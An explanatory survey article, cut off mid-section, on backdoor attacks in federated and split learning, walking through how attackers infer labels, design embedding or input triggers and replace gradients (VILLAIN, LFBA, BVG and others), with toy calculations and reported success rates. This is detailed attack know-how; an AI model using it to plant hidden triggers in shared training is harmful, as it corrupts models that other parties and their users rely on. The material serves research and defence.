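# Backdoor attacks on federated and split learning: how triggers are designed, optimised and activated

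## How training is divided between parties, and what a backdoor needs

Federated learning and split learning train one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and keep separate. The parties might be phones, each with its owner's messages, or a bank and a shop that hold different data about the same customers. Each party computes on its own data and sends out only the results, such as a change to the model's weights or the output of one layer. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the term federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile devices in mind. Gupta and Raskar introduced split learning in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (2018), cutting a network in two so that health and finance organisations could train it without handing over records.

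A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained model. The model answers ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a certain pattern (the trigger), it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance (the target class). To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to interfere with training, which federated and split learning open to outside parties whose data nobody else can inspect. The same secrecy also limits the attacker, who may not have access to the labels or most of the network, or any control over what happens to the model afterwards.

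### Horizontal federated learning

In horizontal federated learning the clients hold different samples with the same features. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, describe a round as follows. The server picks $m$ of the $n$ clients at random and sends them the current shared model $G^t$. Each client trains a copy on its own data, which gives a local model $L_i^{t+1}$, and returns the difference. The server then computes

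$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

The global learning rate $\eta$ controls how far the shared model moves in each round. When $\eta = n/m$, the new shared model is the average of the local models. The image experiments in that 2018 work used 100 clients, 10 per round, with $\eta = 1$, so each participating client's change was divided by 100 before it was added to the shared model.

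A malicious client holds labelled data and the whole network. It can train however it likes and edit the weights before returning them, but it does not control the averaging or the other clients. The server never sees the data. If the clients use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update, the server does not see the individual updates either. After training, every client runs the finished model by itself.

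### Vertical federated learning

In vertical federated learning the parties hold different features of the same samples. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, give the example of an insurer that wants to predict risk with help from a maker of wearable devices and a health-care centre. The insurer has the labels and is the active party; the other two contribute only features and are passive parties. They first match their records with a protocol that finds the customers they have in common and reveals nothing about the rest. A training step then goes like this:

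1. The active party chooses a batch of customers and sends out their IDs.
2. Each passive party $k$ runs its features through its own network, the bottom model, and sends back the resulting vector $H_k$, the embedding.
3. The active party combines the embeddings, feeds them to its classifier (the top model), compares the prediction with the true label and updates the top model.
4. It returns to each passive party the gradient $\partial \ell / \partial H_k$, which tells that party how the loss $\ell$ would change if its embedding changed.
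5. Each passive party applies the chain rule, $\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H_k}\frac{\partial H_k}{\partial \theta_k}$, and updates the weights $\theta_k$ of its bottom model.

The survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of top model. It can be a fixed function with nothing to train, such as one that adds up the embeddings and turns the sum into probabilities, or a network with its own trainable weights. The distinction matters for backdoors because a trainable top model can undo an attacker's work.

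No party has a complete model, so every party has to take part in every prediction. When a new customer applies, the wearable maker computes an embedding and sends it in. A dishonest passive party therefore already has the access it needs to activate its own backdoor.

Liu, Yi and Chen (2020), in *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning*, compared the passive party's position with that of a horizontal client. The passive party has only some of the features and weights, and usually no labels. But it takes part in training on every batch, and no server averages its contribution with those of many honest parties. Liu, Yi and Chen set aside the case of a dishonest active party as too easy, since that party can compute its gradients from a backdoor loss and send them out.

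### Split learning, with and without sharing labels

Split learning divides a network between a client and a server at a chosen layer, called the cut layer. In Gupta and Raskar's protocol, the client runs its data through the lower layers and sends the output and the labels to the server. The server runs the upper layers, computes the loss, backpropagates the gradient to the cut layer and sends it back to the client, which finishes the backward pass through its own layers. Gupta and Raskar showed that the result is the same as training on one machine, because the chain rule applies wherever the network is cut. When there are several clients, they take turns, and each begins by fetching the lower-layer weights from the client that trained last.

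In the second version, Alice doesn't have to share her labels. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, call it U-shaped because the network bends back to where it started. As the client, she holds the first layers and the last few. She sends an embedding to the server, which runs the middle layers and returns their output. She then completes the prediction and computes the loss locally. Gradients travel from her last layers through the server's middle layers to her first layers. The server still does most of the computing, but it doesn't see the inputs, labels or final predictions.

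Papers differ on which party starts out with the labels. In Gupta and Raskar's design, the client has them and sends them to the server. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025), in its review of attacks, describes the basic version as one where the client has the features and the server has the labels, so a malicious client must infer the labels. That is the vertical arrangement with a trainable top model, which Vepakomma and colleagues included among their configurations. Papers on "vertical split learning" and "vertical federated learning" may well concern the same system.

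Ordinary split learning is slow because only one client trains at a time. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) combines it with horizontal federated learning. All clients send their embeddings in parallel to a main server, which runs the upper layers, while a second server averages the clients' lower layers. A malicious client in such a system holds only the lower layers, and the averaging dilutes its changes to them.

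| Party | Sees in training | Can alter in training | Can alter at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal client | Own samples and labels; whole shared model | Own data and labels; the update it returns | Inputs within its reach |
| Horizontal server | Client updates, or only their sum | The shared model | Nothing, once clients run the model themselves |
| Passive party | Own features; gradients for its embeddings | Own features, bottom model and embeddings | Its embedding |
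| Active party | Labels, all embeddings, top model | Labels, top model, returned gradients | The answer itself |
| Split client, labels sent | Own samples and labels; lower layers; gradients at the cut | Own data, labels and embeddings | Inputs and embeddings |
| Split server, labels sent | Embeddings and labels; upper layers | Upper layers; returned gradients | The answer itself |
| Split client, labels kept | Own samples and labels; first and last layers | Own data, labels and layers; embeddings; gradients it sends up | Inputs, embeddings and the answer |
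| Split server, labels kept | Embeddings; middle layers; gradients from the client | Middle layers; the outputs and gradients it sends | The output it passes to the client's last layers |

The table lists what the protocols grant, but researchers who design attacks often give the attacker more, usually auxiliary data, which is similar to the training set but comes from outside it. *SecureSplit* (2026) assumes the attacker has a limited amount of labelled auxiliary data. *Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives a malicious server an unlabelled auxiliary set about a tenth the size of the client's training set. Zhao and colleagues object that a real passive party would probably not know how many classes there are, let alone have examples of one, which is a reason for caution about attacks that assume a few labelled samples.

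### The two-part objective

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, write the attacker's goal as one sum to minimise. With the target class written out as $t$, it is

$$\min_w \; \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(f_w(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\in B} \ell\big(f_w(\tilde{x}),\,t\big)$$

Here $f_w$ is the model with weights $w$, $D$ is a set of clean samples with their true labels $y$, and $\tilde{x}$ is a sample from the set $B$ with the trigger added. The first sum keeps the model accurate on clean samples, since nobody would deploy it otherwise. The second trains the model to assign samples containing the trigger to the target class.

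A horizontal client can minimise this objective directly. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), for example, each malicious client keeps a clean and a triggered view of some of its images, trains on a loss that covers both, and sends the result to the server as any other client does. A passive party cannot compute either sum, because it has no $y$ for the first, cannot replace the true label with $t$ in the second, and holds only part of $f_w$, which both require. Much of the design of vertical and split attacks therefore consists of finding substitutes for what is missing.

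The objective also separates backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to exploit mistakes that a model makes anyway. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that a backdoor moves the boundaries between classes, while an adversarial example exploits where they already are. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) presents an attack that it describes as a triggerless backdoor. A passive party plants no trigger in training, but infers labels, prepares a malicious embedding and swaps it in at prediction time. Because this attack lacks the second term of the objective above, it looks more like an attack on the finished model.

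### Main task accuracy and attack success rate

Two measures correspond to the two sums. Main task accuracy is the share of clean test samples that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test samples from non-target classes that the model assigns to the target class. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) defines attack success rate this way for horizontal attacks.

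Suppose a test set has 1,000 images of class A, 900 of class B and 100 of class C, and the attacker wants the trigger to make the model classify any image as A. The model classifies 1,880 of the 2,000 clean images correctly, so main task accuracy is 94%. The evaluator then adds the trigger to the 1,000 images of B and C. The model assigns 810 of the B images and 10 of the C images to class A, so the attack success rate is 820 out of 1,000, or 82%.

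The count excludes images of class A because the model would label them A even without a backdoor. Some published figures include them. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested ordinary data poisoning with a pixel trigger, the attack failed completely but still scored 10%, because a tenth of the images were of birds, the target class.

The measured success rate also depends on how the evaluator averages. In the example, the trigger works on 90% of B but only 10% of C, which gives 82% when the images are pooled and 50% when the two classes are averaged. Zhao and colleagues prefer class averages because data in real vertical systems tend to be unevenly divided between classes, and a pooled figure can then hide a failure on a small class. They also replace plain accuracy with macro-F1, which weights all classes equally. However, their formula for attack success includes the target class, A, so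 the example scores 67% if all the A images stay A. A perfect two-class model that ignored the trigger would score 50%. On this scale, a score near one divided by the number of classes may therefore mean that the backdoor does not work.

### Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to some training samples and changes their labels to the target class. In the pixel-trigger experiment above, the attacker marked 5 images in each batch of 64 and relabelled them as birds. Clients in horizontal federated learning and U-shaped split learning can do this because they have their own labels.

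Clean-label poisoning leaves every label unchanged. The attacker adds the trigger to samples that already belong to the target class, so nothing looks wrong to someone comparing samples with labels. But if the target class is birds, for example, the model can usually recognise a bird without the trigger, so training puts little weight on the trigger. Pu and colleagues credit Turner and colleagues with the first attack of this kind, which slightly perturbed the images to make their subjects harder to recognise and the trigger more useful for classifying them.

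A passive party has no labels to change, so any poisoning it does must be clean-label. It also does not know which samples belong to the target class, so it cannot simply mark those. Some attacks work out the labels first, while others leave the sample unchanged and tamper with the gradient returned for it.

### Triggers in the input and triggers in the embedding

An input trigger changes the data. It can be an artificial mark, such as a white square in the corner, or a natural feature, such as a green car, which is called a semantic trigger. *Beyond Corner Patches* uses an image-editing model to make people appear to wear black sunglasses. An attacker needs access to the digital image to add a pixel pattern at prediction time, whereas anyone can photograph a green car.

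An embedding trigger skips the data and changes the vector that crosses the cut. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) sorts attacks on split learning by this distinction, calling the two kinds data-level and representation-level. For a party with bottom model $G_k$ and features $x_k$, they amount to

$$\tilde{H}_k = G_k(x_k + \delta) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde{H}_k = G_k(x_k) + \delta$$

In the first case, the top model receives only the bottom model's output for the pattern $\delta$. In the second, it receives $\delta$ itself, and $\delta$ need not correspond to any possible image.

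Embedding triggers should be stronger than input triggers, and there is some evidence that they are. Zhao and colleagues tested both on Satellite, a set of satellite images, while varying the number of parties. Embedding triggers did better both when the attacker supplied half of the top model's input and when it supplied a sixteenth. Their explanation, which they call only plausible, is that an input trigger weakens as it passes through the bottom model. The comparison covers only one dataset, and the attacks differed in other ways too. A horizontal client cannot use embedding triggers, because whoever uses the finished model feeds it inputs and no embedding passes between parties.

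### Trigger mismatch

Even if an attacker does all of this competently, the trigger may have no effect. The reason is often trigger mismatch, a difference between the signal the attacker built the trigger to produce and the signal the trained model links to the target class. Trigger mismatch has three causes.

The triggered sample may keep its true label in training. For example, a passive party might put a trigger on a picture of a cat and adjust its bottom model so that the embedding resembles that of a bird. The active party, unaware of this, still computes the loss against "cat". Liu, Yi and Chen observed that a trainable top model then learns to map this unusual embedding to "cat" as well, so it classifies the picture correctly even though the attacker produced the intended embedding. A fixed top model cannot adapt in this way.

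The attacker may also be unable to see part of the network. Pu and colleagues describe this problem for a server in U-shaped split learning. The server can alter its middle layers so that a certain embedding leads to the target class. But whoever later activates the backdoor can supply only an image, and without the client's first layers the server cannot tell which pattern on an image would produce that embedding. A passive party, by contrast, knows exactly what embedding its trigger produces but can only guess what the top model does with it. In both positions, some attackers train a surrogate, an approximation of the missing part.

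Finally, the model may change after the attacker has made the trigger. A pattern fitted to the shared model at round 50 exploits how that model responds to certain pixels, and the response may be different by round 200. Even a fixed pattern that was never fitted to a model can lose its link to the target class. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2018 that a horizontal client that merely trained on triggered data had almost no success, because averaging cancelled most of its contribution and the shared model soon lost the rest. When they scaled up the attacker's update to survive the averaging, backdoor accuracy rose to nearly 100% in a single round, then declined as honest clients kept training. Backdoors triggered by green cars seemed to fade faster than ones triggered by striped walls. The researchers suspected that green cars were closer to the honest clients' data, so ordinary updates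 overwrote the backdoor.

Not every attacker faces all three problems. A horizontal client has the labels and the whole network, so it mostly faces the third. The server that Pu and colleagues describe tampers with its layers only after training, when the model no longer changes and no one computes losses against the true labels, so its problem is that it can't see the client's layers. A passive party facing a trainable top model can have all three problems at once.

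## Planting a backdoor with one labelled sample or none

A passive party can add a trigger to any training sample, but the active party still trains on that sample's true label. Suppose a task has ten equally common classes and the target class is "plane". If the attacker adds the trigger to random samples, about a tenth of them will be planes, the same share as among the samples without the trigger, so the trigger carries no information about the class. The model learns to associate the trigger with "plane" only if planes are overrepresented among the samples that carry it.

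The attacker therefore has to find some planes without seeing the labels, a step researchers call label inference. It can miss some planes, but most of the samples it picks should be planes. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the published attacks on vertical federated learning and found that all of them require the attacker to identify or infer some samples of the target class. The attacks differ in how much the attacker has to know at the start.

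### VILLAIN: one known sample

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VILLAIN*, described an attack for which one labelled sample is enough. The attacker is an ordinary passive party that happens to know that one of its samples is a plane. It works out other labels from the gradients that the active party returns, by a method that Bai and colleagues call embedding swapping:

1. When sample $i$ comes up in a batch, the attacker sends the correct embedding and records the size of the returned gradient, $\lVert g_i \rVert$.
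2. The next time sample $i$ comes up, the attacker sends the embedding of the known plane instead and records the new size, $\lVert \hat{g}_i \rVert$.
3. It flags sample $i$ as a plane if $\lVert \hat{g}_i \rVert / \lVert g_i \rVert \le \theta$ and $\lVert g_i \rVert \le \mu$, where $\theta$ and $\mu$ are thresholds.

The gradient is large when the model's prediction is far from the true label. Bai and colleagues explain the test in their slides using planes and dogs, and a toy model with the same two classes shows the arithmetic. The attacker sends the top model a single number, $a$, and the other party sends $b$. The top model adds them and predicts "plane" with probability $\sigma(a+b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient returned to the attacker is $\sigma(a+b) - y$, where $y$ is 1 for a plane and 0 for a dog. The known plane has $a = 2$.

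| Unknown sample | $a$ | $b$ | Gradient size before swap | Gradient size after swap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 1.5 | 2 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.6 |
| Dog | −2 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.500 | 28 |

When the unknown sample is a plane, the swapped number still agrees with the other party's number and with the label, so little needs correcting. When the sample is a dog, the two numbers cancel, so the predicted probability of a plane rises to 50% and the active party returns a large correction.

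The threshold $\mu$ is meant to filter out samples that the model currently misclassifies. If the model already mistakes a dog image for a plane, the gradient is large before the swap, and swapping in a plane's embedding barely changes it. The ratio alone might therefore accept the dog image. Bai and colleagues set $\mu$ from the average gradient size.

The test works only after the model has learned something. At the start of training, $a$ and $b$ are near zero for every sample, so the gradient is about 0.5 whatever the attacker sends. The attacker therefore waits several epochs (passes through the training data) before starting the test.

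A drawback of swapping is that every wrong guess trains the model on a plane's embedding with a dog's label. To reduce these errors, the attacker trains a small classifier on its embeddings and the results of earlier swaps, then tests only the samples most likely to be planes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker tested 14 samples in each batch of 128. It also swaps in embeddings chosen at random from samples it has already flagged, because the active party might notice if the same vector arrived repeatedly.

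Fu, Zhang and colleagues had already inferred labels in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) by training a classifier on the attacker's embeddings using some labelled samples. Bai and colleagues compared VILLAIN with this method on CIFAR-10. Of the samples VILLAIN flagged, 96% belonged to the target class, compared with 68% and 76% for two versions of the earlier method.

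### VILLAIN's trigger

Once the attacker has found enough probable planes, it adds a trigger to some of their embeddings. It chooses the elements of the embedding that vary most from sample to sample and adds the vector

$$E = M \otimes (\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = (+\delta, +\delta, -\delta, -\delta, \dots)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for the chosen elements and 0 for the rest, and $\otimes$ multiplies element by element. The size $\delta$ is the average standard deviation of the chosen elements, and $\beta$, which is 0.4 by default, sets the trigger's strength. Suppose an embedding has eight elements and the last four vary most, with an average standard deviation of 2. With the default $\beta$, the trigger is $(0, 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, -0.8, -0.8)$.

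A shift of 0.4 standard deviations is hard to notice in an element that already varies a lot. Bai and colleagues also describe the chosen elements as the most important, presumably because an element that hardly varies is of little use for telling classes apart.

During training the attacker varies the trigger by switching off a few of the chosen elements at random and multiplying the rest by a random number between 0.6 and 1.2. This is meant to stop the top model from memorising one exact pattern, so that it also responds to partial or weaker versions. At prediction time the attacker adds the full trigger without randomness.

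The attacker also raises the learning rate of its own bottom model before poisoning starts, then lowers it again. *VFLIP* (2024), a paper on defences, explains that the higher rate makes the top model depend more on the attacker's embeddings.

Bai and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets and two sets of financial records. By default, two parties each held half the features, and the attacker poisoned 1% of the embeddings it sent. With ten equally common classes, 1% of all samples is a tenth of the target class, so the attacker can miss most of the planes and still find enough to poison. The table gives their results in per cent. The "plain trigger" is a fixed pattern that overwrites part of the embedding, without any randomness, on samples found by the same swapping method.

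| Dataset | Flagged samples that were in the target class | Success with plain trigger | Success with VILLAIN's trigger | VILLAIN's success with the most parties tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 94.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 87.2 (16 parties) |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 96.1 | 23.7 | 98.7 | 23.6 (16 parties) |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 93.2 | 64.6 | 99.6 | 37.3 (16 parties) |
| ImageNette (photographs) | 90.4 | 32.4 | 92.8 | 36.9 (16 parties) |
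| Bank Marketing (records) | 94.1 | 59.4 | 97.8 | 76.9 (6 parties) |
| Give-Me-Some-Credit (records) | 95.2 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 66.2 (6 parties) |

With two parties, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on every dataset and lowered main task accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the trigger's design seems to have mattered more than label quality, as long as most of the labels were right. The plain trigger succeeded 24% of the time when 96% of the flagged samples were correct. VILLAIN's trigger succeeded 79% of the time with the less accurate version of Fu and colleagues' method, which got almost a third of the flagged samples wrong. With ExPLoit, another earlier method, only 19% of the flagged samples were right, and success fell to 17%.

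Both the attack and the label inference weakened as more parties joined. On CIFAR-10 with 16 parties, only 65% of the flagged samples were correct. The toy model may explain why. If 16 parties contribute equally to the dog's total of −4, each sends −0.25. When one of them swaps in a plane's +0.25, the total becomes −3.5 and the gradient grows from 0.018 to 0.029. This 1.6-fold increase is much harder to tell from an ordinary fluctuation than the 28-fold increase with two parties.

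These figures are from 2023. When Zhao and colleagues reran VILLAIN in 2026, using the same set-up for every attack, it scored 10% on CIFAR-10, about what a model without a backdoor would score.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the attack in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also starts from one target sample. Relying on a single labelled sample can be a weak point. In *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested VILLAIN alongside another attack that compares gradients with those of known samples. The second attack sometimes failed completely because it started from a poor example. Its average success rate on MNIST was 37%, plus or minus 36 points.

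### Grouping samples by gradient

In the toy model, an attacker could separate the classes without any labelled sample. The gradient $\sigma(a+b) - y$ is negative for every plane and positive for every dog, so its sign splits the samples into two groups. Something similar holds for more classes. If the top model is a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, the gradient for the attacker's embedding is

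$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H} = W^{\top}(p - e_y)$$

where $W$ holds the weights that act on the attacker's embedding, $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities, and $e_y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Early in training with three classes, $p$ is close to $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ for every sample. Then $p - e_y$ is about $(-\tfrac23, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ for all samples of the first class and $(\tfrac13, -\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$ for all samples of the second. Samples of the same class get almost the same gradient, and an attacker can sort them into groups.

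In *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this kind of information to choose which samples to poison. They say their method, LFBA, needs no extra knowledge about the labels.

Grouping by gradient works best early in training. As the model improves, $p$ approaches $e_y$, the gradients shrink towards zero, and the groups become hard to separate. Zhao and colleagues measured how well gradients clustered by class and found the clusters informative only in early training. Embeddings, by contrast, were useless for clustering until the bottom model had learned to extract features. How long gradients stay informative depends on factors the attacker can't control, such as the difficulty of the task. VILLAIN also uses gradients, but it needs a later stage of training, because a swap only produces a large change once the model relies on the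 attacker's embedding.

Even when the attacker finds the right samples, the model tends to ignore the trigger, which is the usual difficulty in clean-label poisoning. Shen and colleagues ran into this problem and responded by switching selected poisoned samples to make the ordinary features of the target class less useful.

*VFLIP* describes a similar step in another attack, BadVFL. The attacker replaces its share of a target sample with its share of a sample from another class, then adds the trigger. For example, the active party might receive the embedding of half a dog with the trigger, while the label is still "plane". From the attacker's side, this is close to dirty-label poisoning, although nobody has changed a label. The other party's half still shows a plane, so the model can still classify the sample without the trigger, but it is more likely to rely on the trigger than if the attacker's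 half also showed a plane.

Grouping samples doesn't reveal which class each group represents. In the insurance example, the wearable maker might find that its customers fall into four groups, but it wouldn't know which group the insurer considers low-risk. An attacker who wants a particular application approved needs to know that, so Zhao and colleagues still count LFBA among the attacks that require knowledge of the target class.

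They suggest that the attacker could get around this problem by giving each group its own trigger, waiting until the model is in use, and sending triggered embeddings to see how the predictions change. The attacker would need some feedback, but Bai and colleagues note that the active party may not return predictions to the other parties. Planting several triggers at once is also harder than planting one. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, some triggers interfered with each other, and one attack that reached 100% on the most common class failed on all the others.

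Zhao and colleagues also tested how much LFBA depends on correct grouping by varying the quality of its labels. On Vehicle, a dataset where the attack does well, lowering label quality by 20% could cut success by more than 25%. LFBA's own grouping was good on Vehicle but poor on Satellite and on PTB-XL, a set of heart recordings. On Satellite, the attack failed even with the true labels. Across all the datasets in their retest, LFBA's success ranged from 8% to 98%.

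### Inferring labels before training starts

In Lee and colleagues' attack, several passive parties collude to infer the labels from their own features, without using gradients, before joint training begins. In the default experiment, 5 of the 10 clients are attackers. If the clients hold different pieces of the same photograph, one attacker's piece may show only sky, so the attackers first share their pieces. Each attacker shares only with the attackers it is directly linked to, which by default is all of them.

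Each attacker then trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sample into a short code and reconstructs the sample from it. The code has a random part, so the attacker can later draw new codes and generate new samples. The first half of the network outputs the average code $\mu$ for a sample. (This $\mu$ has nothing to do with VILLAIN's threshold.) The training loss is

$$\lambda \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2 + (1-\lambda)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \hat{\lambda}\, \max\big(d(s,p)^2 - d(s,n)^2 + \kappa,\; 0\big)$$

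The first term penalises differences between the sample $x$ and its reconstruction $\bar{x}$. The second keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, from which the attacker can draw new ones. The third, the triplet loss, uses the labels. It compares the average code of a labelled plane $s$ with those of another plane $p$ and of a sample $n$ from a different class, where $d$ is the distance between codes. The loss is zero only when the squared distance from $s$ to $n$ exceeds that from $s$ to $p$ by at least the margin $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.2$, squared distances of 0.5 to the other plane and 0.4 to a dog give a loss of 0.3, which falls to zero once the squared distance to the dog reaches 0.7. Lee and colleagues always use the farthest plane and the nearest non-plane. Training on these hard cases pulls the planes together and pushes other classes away.

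The attacker next trains a classifier on the codes of its labelled samples and applies it to all the other samples. It keeps only the samples that the classifier assigns to the target class with very high confidence, at least 99.85% for CIFAR-10. The attackers then vote and poison only samples that a majority has chosen.

To poison a sample, each attacker replaces its features with a newly generated example of the target class and adds its part of the trigger, a bright rectangle with a dark cross. The generated examples vary but the trigger stays the same, so the trigger should be the more reliable clue for the top model. The attackers poison 1% of the samples, or 0.5% on the hardest dataset.

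Lee and colleagues tested the attack with individual parts removed. On CIFAR-10, success fell from 98% to 12% when the attackers kept their original features instead of generated ones, and from 93% to 76% without the triplet loss. When every attacker also had its own small trigger, removing the vote reduced success from 99% to 34%. Without the vote, attackers mark different samples, so many samples carry only part of the trigger.

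In the main comparison, the attack reached 95% on MNIST, 88% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 94% on CIFAR-10, while VILLAIN reached 53%, 42% and 67%. However, VILLAIN was designed for one attacker, so Lee and colleagues had to add voting and a divided trigger to extend it to five.

The advantage of not using gradients is clearest when the active party adds noise to them. With a small amount of noise, the new attack still reached 81–90%, while VILLAIN fell to between 0.7% and 2.3%. VILLAIN's test compares gradients that are already close to zero for samples the model classifies well, so a little noise hides the difference. The noise also lowered main task accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 58% to 48% under the new attack and to 33% under VILLAIN.

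The attackers still need labels, and far more of them than in VILLAIN. Depending on the dataset, they started with 350 to 560 labelled samples, less than 1% of the training data. Roughly 50 to 75 of these belonged to the target class. The rest came from other classes, because the triplet loss and the classifier both require samples from outside the target class. The default experiment also gives the attackers half of the clients and lets them pool their raw features.

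### Four known nodes in a graph

*Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents BVG, an attack that does not require label inference. It needs the labels of at most four training samples, all from the target class. BVG applies to graph neural networks, which compute each node's embedding from its own attributes and those of its neighbours. In the paper's example, each node is a person, and the parties hold different attributes and connections for the same people. A lender has transaction records and credit labels, a social media company has social connections, and a shop has purchase records.

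All the parties work with the same list of people, so the attacker can't add fake ones and instead changes the attributes it holds. The trigger has several parts, $\delta = (\delta_0, \delta_1, \dots, \delta_M)$. The attacker adds $\delta_0$ to the node it wants the model to misclassify, $\delta_1$ to that node's direct neighbours, $\delta_2$ to their neighbours, and so on. A graph network passes information along these connections, so changes to the neighbours also affect the node's embedding.

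The trigger starts at zero, and the attacker improves it while the joint model trains:

1. The attacker adds the current trigger to the four known nodes and their neighbours, and sends the resulting embeddings.
2. The active party computes its ordinary loss and returns the gradients.
3. The attacker uses the chain rule to carry the gradient back through its bottom model to the trigger itself, giving $\nabla_\delta \ell$.
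4. It updates the trigger by $\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_\delta \ell)\big)$.

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each element, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ limits the size of the trigger. The procedure works because the four nodes belong to the target class. Their true label is therefore the attacker's target label, so when the active party compares its prediction for a triggered node with the true label, it unknowingly computes the second sum of the backdoor objective. The attacker never has to see the top model. Each step changes the trigger to make the model more confident in the target class, and the attacker can then add the same trigger to other nodes.

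With so few samples, a backdoor that works after one epoch may stop working after the next. The attacker can't check directly, because it doesn't see the model's predictions during training. Yang and colleagues assume that if the backdoor is working, the triggered nodes will have similar embeddings, and they measure this by the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i\rVert\,\lVert H_j\rVert}$$

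Each node is also paired with itself, so four identical embeddings score 1 and four perpendicular ones score 0.25. If the score is above a threshold, the attacker keeps the latest changes to the trigger and its bottom model. Otherwise, it restores the versions from the previous epoch. This check is indirect because embeddings can be similar without leading to the target class.

Yang and colleagues tested BVG on three standard graph datasets with between 2,708 and 19,717 nodes, using three kinds of graph network. With two parties and four known nodes, average success ranged from 99.1% to 100%. VILLAIN, adapted to graphs, reached 87–99%. An adapted version of TECB ranged from 12% to 90%. *A Practical Clean-Label Backdoor Attack with Limited Information in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TECB for an attacker with 0.1% of the labels. Main task accuracy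 under BVG was between 64% and 76%, in most cases close to the best among the attacks. BVG's success fell slightly with three and four parties, and it is unclear how well it would work with 16, the number that weakened VILLAIN.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even four labels are more than a passive party should have, but argue that an attacker could buy them. This seems plausible in their credit example, where the attacker would need to find four people whom the lender considers creditworthy. It is less plausible when the active party keeps the purpose of the model secret, because the attacker wouldn't know which labels to buy.

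## Replacing the gradient of a triggered sample

An attacker that can't find many samples of the target class can instead put the trigger on samples of any class and change what its own bottom model learns from them. Liu, Yi and Chen proposed this in 2020 and called it gradient replacement. The attacker sends its embeddings as usual, and the active party returns the gradients. The attacker then discards the gradient for each triggered sample and updates its bottom model with a gradient from a target-class sample.

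### How the true label works against the trigger

Suppose the classes are dog, plane and ship, in that order, and the attacker wants triggered samples to be classified as "plane". Each party's bottom model outputs one number per class. The active party's fixed top model adds up these outputs for each class and applies a softmax to get probabilities. The gradient it returns is $p - e_y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0s elsewhere.

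The attacker puts the trigger on a dog, and the model predicts $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. The active party knows that the sample is a dog, so it returns

$$(0.7,\ 0.2,\ 0.1) - (1,\ 0,\ 0) = (-0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.1)$$

Gradient descent moves each output in the opposite direction to its gradient. If the attacker applies this gradient, its bottom model learns to give the triggered dog a higher score for "dog" and a lower one for "plane", which is the reverse of what the attacker wants. If the label were "plane", the active party would return

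$$(0.7,\ 0.2,\ 0.1) - (0,\ 1,\ 0) = (0.7,\ -0.8,\ 0.1)$$

The attacker can compute this second vector itself. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the only negative entry in the returned gradient is the one for the true class. The attacker adds 1 to that entry and subtracts 1 from the entry for planes, so the update lowers the dog score and raises the plane score. Samples without the trigger keep their ordinary gradients, so the bottom model learns to raise the plane score only when the trigger is present.

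To do this, the attacker has to know which of the three positions represents planes. They can find out from a single sample they know is a plane, because the negative entry in its gradient is in that position.

### Copying the gradient of a known sample

With a trainable top model, the attacker can no longer relabel a gradient this way. Its embedding might have 32 elements, none of which stands for a particular class, so the signs in the gradient don't reveal the label directly. For this case, Liu, Yi and Chen assume that the attacker knows one sample of the target class and copies its gradient:

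1. When the known plane comes up in a batch, the attacker records the gradient that the active party returns for it, $g_{\text{rec}}$.
2. When a triggered sample $i$ comes up, the attacker replaces its gradient with $\gamma g_{\text{rec}}$, where $\gamma$ is an amplification factor.
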